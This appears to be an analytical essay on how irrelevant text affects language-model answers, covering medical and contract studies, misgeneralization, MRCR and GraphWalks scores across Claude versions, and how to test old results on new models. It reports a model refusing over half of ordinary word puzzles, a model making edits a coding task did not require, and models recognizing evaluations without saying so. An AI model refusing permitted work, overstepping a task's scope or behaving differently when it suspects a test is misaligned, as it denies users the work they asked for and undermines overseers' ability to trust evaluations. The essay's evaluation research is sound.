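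The study handles random variation well because it compared changes in advice after the message was altered with changes between repeated runs on the original message. On the question of whether a patient could manage at home, extra spaces changed the advice 6.4 percentage points more often than a repeated run did, and colourful language 12.9 points more often. Some changes were dangerous, as cases in which a model switched to advising a patient to stay at home against the clinicians' judgment rose by about 4 points on average.

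Overall accuracy on these messages hardly changed, because harmful and helpful changes cancelled out. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern on standard benchmarks with recent models. Even meaningless made-up words changed a small fraction of answers, improving some and spoiling others, and the affected questions differed from model to model. A hospital therefore can't conclude from a small overall drop that irrelevant text won't change the advice for a particular patient. The separate counts of gains and losses are more useful for judging that risk than the difference between them.

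Some of the altered messages fail the irrelevance check. A patient who writes that the pain is "possibly getting worse" tells the doctor something different from one who writes that it is "getting worse". Llama 3 8B wrote the hesitant and colourful versions, and may also have changed more than the tone. The results for extra spaces don't have this problem.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home. But in the paper, figures of this size count changes in either direction, and changes towards less care rose by about 4.6 points.

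Clinicians would not necessarily do better than language models. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students and four models answered the same three questions about 800 cases, some of them with changed gender, style or format. The researchers conclude that the models were more sensitive to gender and style than the students. The students were more sensitive to format and recommended fewer resources when a model had turned the case into a conversation or a summary.

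Some of the evidence on gender and style uses mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other. This can mislead when comparing models with people if one of them almost always gives the same answer. A model that never recommends managing at home has a mutual information of zero, even though it never changes its answer. A person who recommends it in half of the cases and changes one answer in ten scores 0.53 bits, and so looks far more stable. The models in this study very rarely recommended managing at home, so counting changed answers would be a fairer comparison.

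### What real records add

Real records contain much more surplus text than any of these tests. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) describes a trial at two academic medical centres in which frontier models filled in heart-disease registries from patients' records. In a pilot, a question about a patient's history had 89 candidate sources on average, and the model classified fewer than half of them as usable. In the main trial, the models answered 89.6% of 4,214 questions correctly. Accuracy ranged from 96.1% on simple yes-or-no questions to 62.0% on those that required the most clinical judgment.

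A distractor score should predict this kind of outcome, but the trial doesn't show how many of the errors came from extra text. The hardest questions were also the most ambiguous, so a model could fail them even when given only the relevant documents. In law, the contract test by Gupta and colleagues has a similar limitation because it didn't control for length.

An organization doesn't need to rely on distractor scores if it can measure the effect of irrelevant information on its own records. It could take 200 past cases, have staff mark the documents that each answer needs, and run the model on the full record, on the marked documents alone, and on the marked documents padded with neutral text. The result would apply only to that model and that kind of record, but that is often all the organization needs to know.

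### Misgeneralization

Misgeneralization starts in training. When a misleading cue and the right answer nearly always occur together, a model can learn to follow the cue, and nobody notices until one occurs without the other.

In shortcut learning, the model learns the wrong cue for an answer. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, words such as "no" and "never" often appear in contradictions, so a model may learn to treat a negative word as a sign of contradiction. Given "The dog is asleep" and "The dog is not running", such a model would answer that the sentences contradict, although the second follows from the first.

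In goal misgeneralization, a model learns to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go to the end, which during training had always earned the same reward as getting the coin.

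In a distractor test, by contrast, the tester adds a cue when the model is already in use. A CoinRun agent might behave the same when a tree is added to the level, and so pass the test while still pursuing the wrong goal. To expose the problem, the tester has to move the coin, which changes what the agent should do. In Zhang and Li's terms, the distractor test measures invariance, while moving the coin measures responsiveness.

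An error caused by a distractor can reveal a shortcut the model learned in training if the distractor happens to contain the cue that triggers it. For example, a model that has learned to use every number in a school math problem will also use an irrelevant one. But extra text can also cause a wrong answer by making the prompt longer or leading the model to skip its checks, and these errors need not involve a learned shortcut.

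A better distractor score can even hide misgeneralization. When Jia and Liang retrained a reading system, its score doubled, but it had apparently just learned new shortcuts.

No published study seems to have measured both distractibility and a separate misgeneralization outcome in the same models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes a useful way to measure misgeneralization, which is to train models on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contain a misleading cue, then measure their accuracy. On one instruction-following task, models trained with DPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer better responses, scored 40.1% when 10% of the examples contained the cue and 37.1% when 90% did. Because the experimenter plants the cue, they know what the model could have learned to follow. A natural next step would be to test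 the same models with distractors before this training.

In the grades task by Gema and colleagues, longer reasoning led models to rely more on weak predictors. This result is not a substitute for evidence from real use, because nobody knows what the models had learned about sleep and stress in training.

### A study that would test the prediction

Gevers and Daelemans (2026) provide a good template in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They tested 23 open-weight models from six families to see whether scores on common-sense tests predict performance on eight other tasks, such as understanding a character's false belief. They also checked whether the predictions held after accounting for general capability.

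Many of the simple correlations were high, but none remained statistically significant after controlling for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks. Repaired versions of the benchmarks didn't predict better. For example, the original WinoGrande test had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, while a paraphrased version had a correlation of only 0.35. Removing ambiguous items from a distractor test is still worthwhile, but it may not make the score a better predictor.

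A similar study of distractor scores would need the following parts.

1. Enough models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation $r$ after controlling for $k$ other variables, the study needs roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{arctanh} r}\right)^2 + 3 + k$$

models. For a correlation of 0.4 and three controls, that is about 50. With 23 models, the study would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the negative result of Gevers and Daelemans doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Models from the same family resemble each other, which makes the real requirement higher still.

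2. Scores fixed in advance. The researchers should publish the distractors, the scoring rule and the main measure before they look at any outcome. Otherwise they could try the drop in points, the relative drop and the share of changed answers, each for several kinds of distractor, and report whichever predicted best. For open-weight models, the overlap of retrieval heads between the test and real documents could be a second predictor.

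3. Separate outcomes. For ranking, the outcome is accuracy on realistic tasks. For errors from surplus text, it is the difference between the full record and the marked documents, as in the hospital example. For misgeneralization, it is how often the model follows a cue or goal from training after the experimenter has separated it from the right one. Each outcome needs its own clean runs, so that luck in one run can't affect both the predictor and the outcome.

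4. A control for general capability. If $x$ is the distractor score, $y$ the outcome and $z$ general capability, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

In the results of Vishwanath and colleagues, the loss from jokes had a correlation of about 0.41 with the loss from textbook passages and about −0.76 with accuracy on the clean questions. If the loss from textbook passages has a correlation of −0.54 with clean accuracy, the partial correlation between the two losses, controlling for clean accuracy, is zero. The distractor score then adds nothing to what the clean score already predicts.

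5. Failures held back for the final test. The researchers should fit the prediction on all model families but one, predict the failures of the remaining family, and repeat this for each family. Gevers and Daelemans did this and measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that the prediction explains. A negative value means that predicting the average for every model would have been better. Adding common-sense scores to the controls raised $R^2$ from −0.28 to 0.48 for the false-belief task, and from 0.04 to 0.45 for a task about physical events. For two other tasks, on sarcasm and on conversational meaning, every prediction that included those scores had a negative $R^2$. A distractor score could likewise turn out to predict errors on medical records and be useless for contracts, so the study should report each kind of document separately.

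## Whether results carry over to frontier models

Developers would replace most of a set of 50 models before anyone could finish testing them. Scores on MRCR illustrate how quickly distractor results can go out of date. In this test, a model must reproduce one of several replies to identical requests in a long chat. With eight identical requests and prompts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 10.8 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.9 in February 2026, and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 59.2 in April.

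### The fall on MRCR

Developers publish a system card, a report on capabilities and safety, with each major model. Most of the scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. The table takes Opus 4.7's MRCR scores on shorter prompts from *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, and those on longer prompts from *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026).

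| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 256K | 91.9 | 59.2 | No score |
| MRCR, 1M | 78.3 | 32.2 | No score |
| GraphWalks search, 256K | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 |
| GraphWalks search, 1M | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 |
| GraphWalks parents, 256K | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| GraphWalks parents, 1M | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 |

In GraphWalks, the model must find either the nodes a given number of steps from a starting node (the search task) or every node with a connection leading directly to a given node (the parents task).

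Opus 4.7 lost 32.7 points on MRCR with the shorter prompts and 46.1 with the longer ones. Three of its four GraphWalks scores rose, and the fourth fell by 1.8 points, which could easily be chance with 100 problems. Its coding improved too, for instance from 58% to 70% on a benchmark from the maker of the code editor Cursor.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, replied on X that the company had been slowly phasing out MRCR and had kept it in the Opus 4.7 card for scientific honesty. Cherny objected that MRCR stacks up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long context. Cherny said that Anthropic cared more about applied work with long text than about finding needles, which Cherny thought GraphWalks reflected better, and that the model had done very well on long code inside the company.

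### Why the score may have fallen

thezvi suggests that Opus 4.6 owed its high score to a very large thinking budget, a fixed allowance of reasoning tokens that Opus 4.7 no longer supports. Opus 4.7 has only adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. But Opus 4.6 didn't need the fixed budget. On the shorter prompts it scored 91.9 with a budget of 64,000 tokens and 93.0 with adaptive thinking at maximum effort. For this explanation to work, Opus 4.7 would have to choose to reason much less on these prompts than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic's launch announcement describes the opposite tendency at higher effort levels, though mainly for the later turns of agent tasks. A count of the reasoning tokens that each model spent on MRCR would help to settle this.

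Opus 4.7 may also have declined some of the prompts. In tests by Lech Mazur that thezvi quotes, it refused more than half of a set of word puzzles. On the rest it scored 90.9%, compared with 94.7% for Opus 4.6. A refusal on MRCR scores zero, as does a response without the required prefix. If Opus 4.6 had refused a third of the prompts, its score would have fallen to about 61, so refusals could explain nearly the whole difference. This is only a hypothesis, but reading the failed responses would check it.

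The new model's tokenizer is a less likely explanation. According to Anthropic, it can split the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, so the same conversations may have been longer for Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.6 lost only 13.6 points when the prompts became about four times as long, so a 35% increase is unlikely to explain a 33-point drop.

Opus 4.7 may really be worse at telling near-identical items apart. Its gains on GraphWalks don't rule this out, because the model can follow links there by matching unique node names exactly, while the eight requests in MRCR differ only in their order, so the model has to count them. The loss was also larger on longer prompts, which fits this explanation, although too little reasoning might produce the same pattern.

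### Whether Anthropic had good reason to drop the test

MRCR resembles some real tasks, such as returning to an earlier draft of a letter or finding one version of a contract in a folder of several. Cherny still has a point about realism, since few people ask for eight poems about tapirs and then want to see the third again. But GraphWalks, which uses lists of random hexadecimal names, is hardly more realistic, and it is also full of distractors. A better argument would be evidence that GraphWalks predicts performance on long coding tasks and MRCR doesn't. The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 fits that claim, but it is a single comparison.

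Some users' impressions also fit it. One user quoted by thezvi worked with 400,000 to 500,000 tokens without the model going badly wrong, and another said Opus 4.7 was the first model to consistently understand a long unpublished story. Neither task obviously requires telling identical requests apart, so these reports are compatible with a real decline on MRCR.

Anthropic also has an interest in dropping a test on which its model did badly. The timing is some evidence against that motive, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview already had GraphWalks as its only long-context test nine days before the Opus 4.7 card came out. Anthropic then published Opus 4.7's low MRCR score when it could have left it out. But it may have known that score before it published the Mythos Preview card. The Opus 4.8 card has no MRCR score, so readers can't tell from it whether the newer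 model recovered. GraphWalks is also harder to check, because its longer prompts exceed the limit of Anthropic's public interface.

Cherny expected future cards to include GraphWalks. The Opus 4.8 card did, but the long-context section of Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains only ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden checks after one session of up to a million tokens and 93% after five. Anthropic argues that the tasks use the full range of context lengths and closely resemble practical work. That is a good reason to use ProgramBench, but it has no version without irrelevant text, so a failure could come from distraction or from bad programming.

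Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate of 43.9% on Artificial Analysis' medical records has the same limitation. A tester can check how well Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 handles near-identical items by running the public MRCR files with two and with eight identical requests at the same length. The difference between the two scores is much closer to a measure of distraction than either score alone.

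### One model, several scores

A score for a frontier model depends heavily on how the developer ran and averaged the test. These are Opus 4.6's scores on the GraphWalks search task:

| Prompts | Thinking budget of 64,000 tokens | Adaptive thinking, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| 256K | 61.5 | 61.1 |
| 256K and 1M together | 41.2 | 38.7 |
| 1M | 20.9 | 16.3 |

The 20.9 can be calculated from the two scores above it because each length has 100 problems. Anthropic labelled the combined score "1M" in February, then began reporting the two lengths separately in May. Comparing February's 38.7 with Opus 4.8's 68.1 on the 1M prompts would suggest a gain of 29.4 points, but the gain on the same prompts was 51.8.

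A combined score can also move in the opposite direction from one of its components. The parents score averaged over both prompt lengths rose from 72.0 for Opus 4.6 to 75.1 for Opus 4.7, but the score on the shorter prompts fell slightly.

The scoring rule matters as well. GraphWalks uses

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the listed nodes that are right and $R$ is the share of the right nodes that the model lists. On some problems the right answer is that there are no such nodes. The published code gives zero for a correct empty answer, and Anthropic changed this to full marks. It also reworded the search question, because some models listed all nodes up to the given depth instead of only those at exactly that depth. Both changes are sensible, but they make scores from different developers hard to compare. The GPT-5.5 scores beside Claude's in the Opus 4.8 card come from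 OpenAI's own announcement, and OpenAI may have used the original rules. If a tenth of the problems have an empty answer, those rules would limit even a perfect model to 90.

Scores on the same test can differ depending on who runs it. Context Arena, an independent site, gave GPT-5.2 a score of 63.9 on the shorter MRCR prompts, while OpenAI reported 70.0.

More effort doesn't always raise a score. On the longer MRCR prompts, Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher with the fixed budget (78.3) than at maximum effort (76.0). On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Anthropic found that Opus 5 did best at medium effort, because at the highest settings it made edits the task didn't require. A short instruction to stay within the task restored its performance on most of the affected items. Published scores may also come from a setting that few customers use. Anthropic ran its Opus 5.5 tests at maximum effort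 unless it noted otherwise, but its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives the default as medium.

The software around a model can change what the model has to ignore. In some of its web research tests, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 summarize its earlier context at 50,000 tokens, and in one of them it let Opus 4.8 continue to 200,000. A summary could leave out a distractor, or keep it without the text that showed it was irrelevant, like the paid invoice that an agent copied into a table.

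A prompt sent to a frontier model is sometimes answered by a different model. Anthropic (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that detect topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they detect one in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model takes over. Developers who use the programming interface get a refusal by default but can choose the same substitution. In Anthropic's run of FrontierBench, a set of technical tasks, the safeguards were triggered on 26% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 took over. In a distractor test, an irrelevant sentence about a toxic chemical could cause the same switch. The tester would then be comparing Fable 5 on the clean version with Opus 4.8 on the distracted one, so it is important to record which model answered.

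### Saturation and consistency

Opus 4.8's 99.3 on the shorter parents prompts leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Nor does a perfect score mean that failures have stopped. If a model makes no mistakes on $n$ independent items, its true failure rate $p$ could still be as high as the value that satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 distracted invoices without a mistake, the failure rate could still be 3%, which would mean 300 mistakes in 10,000 invoices. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 items.

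A high average can also hide inconsistent answers. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each easy question correctly on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will be right on all five of five attempts for only $0.97^5 \approx 86\%$ of those questions. This matters because someone who asks an agent to do the same job every day needs it to be right every time.

A tester could therefore give credit only when the model solves all five distracted versions of a problem, much as macro accuracy on GSM-IC does. The clean score should also require five correct answers to the original problem, or ordinary variation between runs would look like distraction.

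### Test formats in training

A model may also score high because it was trained on the test or on similar tasks. OpenAI released its MRCR files in April 2025, and Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on public web data up to May 2025, so the model may have memorized some answers. Training on similar conversations is probably a bigger concern, since a developer can generate any number of them, whether to improve a model's score or just to teach it to use long text.

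Such training could help explain why Opus 4.6 was so far ahead of its rivals in February, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.4. It would also offer another possible explanation for the fall. Opus 4.7 may have had less of this training, so its score may be closer to what Opus 4.6 could do on unfamiliar material. No direct evidence supports this, and a real improvement in handling long text could have produced the same lead.

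A tester can look for practice effects by keeping the structure of MRCR but changing the content and wording. Instead of poems about tapirs, the conversation could contain eight drafts of an email to a supplier, and the question could ask for the draft before last. If a model does well on the poems and badly on the emails, while models that are unlikely to have trained on MRCR do equally well on both, then familiarity with the format is a good explanation for the gap.

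### From small open models to large ones

Researchers often use small open-weight models because they are cheap and anyone can examine them. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much results vary with model size by giving text versions of 13 tasks from human psychology to 54 open-weight models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters.

One of these is the Stroop task, in which people have to name the ink colour of a printed word. The text version replaces the ink with a label, so a model that sees the word "red" with the colour label "blue" should answer "blue". The models were right 92.6% of the time when the word and the label agreed, and 55.5% when they conflicted. People's accuracy in the original experiment fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%.

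The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters lost about 9 points on average instead of 37. Only three of the nine lost more than people did, but the 95% interval for the average difference runs from 3 points less interference than people to 14 points more. Across the whole panel, Hou and colleagues found no reliable relationship between interference and the logarithm of model size. Most large models can probably ignore the word, but the study doesn't establish how quickly the problem shrinks with size.

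In the clean version, a model can answer correctly by reading the word when it agrees with the label, so a score of 92.6% doesn't show that the model understood the instruction to use the label. Some of the 37-point drop may therefore come from misunderstanding the task.

Another failure did not shrink with model size. In the 2-back task, the model sees a series of letters and must say whether the latest letter matches the one two places before. On ordinary letters that didn't match, the models wrongly reported a match 32.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for people. Among the nine large models, the gap with people was 35 percentage points instead of 26, again with a wide interval.

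Of the 32 models that met a minimum standard on this task, only the three that reason before answering reached a balanced accuracy of 80%, though they have just 4 to 14 billion parameters. None of the nine large models reasons this way, whereas current frontier models do. Extrapolating from small to large models could therefore miss the effect of reasoning, which may matter more than size. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so the results don't directly show how a frontier model would perform.

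Size can also work in the opposite direction, as on DistractionIF, where the largest Qwen3 model did worse than the smallest.

### Models that recognize a test

In a 2024 needle test, Anthropic asked Claude 3 Opus about pizza toppings. The model found the planted sentence and added that it looked out of place among texts about programming and startups, and that someone might have put it there as a joke or a test.

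This kind of recognition can raise or lower a model's score on a distractor test. A model that treats a prompt as a likely test may look for a trick and ignore a distractor that would mislead it in an ordinary document. With adaptive thinking, it might also do little reasoning on a puzzle that looks artificial, which could explain Opus 4.7's MRCR score.

Reading the chain of thought isn't enough to rule this out, because Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, and the model did not always put it into words. Anthropic judged the effect on Opus 4.8's behaviour to be modest, but it based that judgement on safety tests, so it may not apply to distractors.

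The easiest check is to run the same distractors in two settings, a bare exam question and a realistic document with a practical request. The realistic version needs its own copy without distractors, since the document's extra text could change the difficulty. The tester could also tell the model that it is taking a test. If this reduces the drop in performance caused by the distractors, recognizing the test probably matters. If it changes nothing, either recognition has no effect or the model had already recognized the test. With an open-weight model, a researcher could also suppress the internal signals associated with being tested, as Anthropic did in other evaluations of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

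### Judging an old result today

Irrelevant sentences lowered the accuracy of code-davinci-002, a model from 2022, by 22.6 points on GSM-IC. Anyone who wants to rely on this result for a current model should check whether it holds for that model.

1. Which part of the result is supposed to carry over? The 22.6 points describe one old model. That sentences on the problem's own topic do more harm than unrelated ones is a better candidate, because later studies found much the same with hard negatives in search results.

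2. Are the items sound? If a new study reports that a drop has disappeared, its items may have changed along with the models. In the 2026 re-test of GSM-NoOp, the drop also vanished for GPT-4o, which was in the original study.

3. Do the scores come from the same test? For MRCR, this means the same version, number of identical requests, prompt lengths and scoring rule. A combined score for several lengths should be compared only with another combined score.

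4. Is there room for a drop? If the current model solves every problem with and without the distractor, the test needs harder problems or more of them.

5. Could the model have practised the format? GSM-IC has been public since 2023, so new distractors in a different style would give a more convincing result than the original templates.

6. Does the old model resemble the new one in the ways that matter? Code-davinci-002 had no training in long reasoning. A result from a recent small model that reasons may be more relevant than one from a larger model that doesn't.

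7. What produced the answer? The tester should record the effort setting, the number of reasoning tokens, refusals, any switch to another model and any summary of earlier text. The setting should be the one that people will use in practice.

8. Who chose which results to publish? If a developer has stopped reporting a test, an independent run is worth looking for, especially if its last published score was a bad one.

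9. Does the drop appear in a fresh run? Two hundred problems, each clean, distracted and padded with neutral filler, are enough to detect a large effect. It helps to include an older model that is still available and that showed the drop in the original study. If that model shows the drop again and the new one doesn't, the improvement is probably real. If neither shows it, the new test may simply be easier than the old one.
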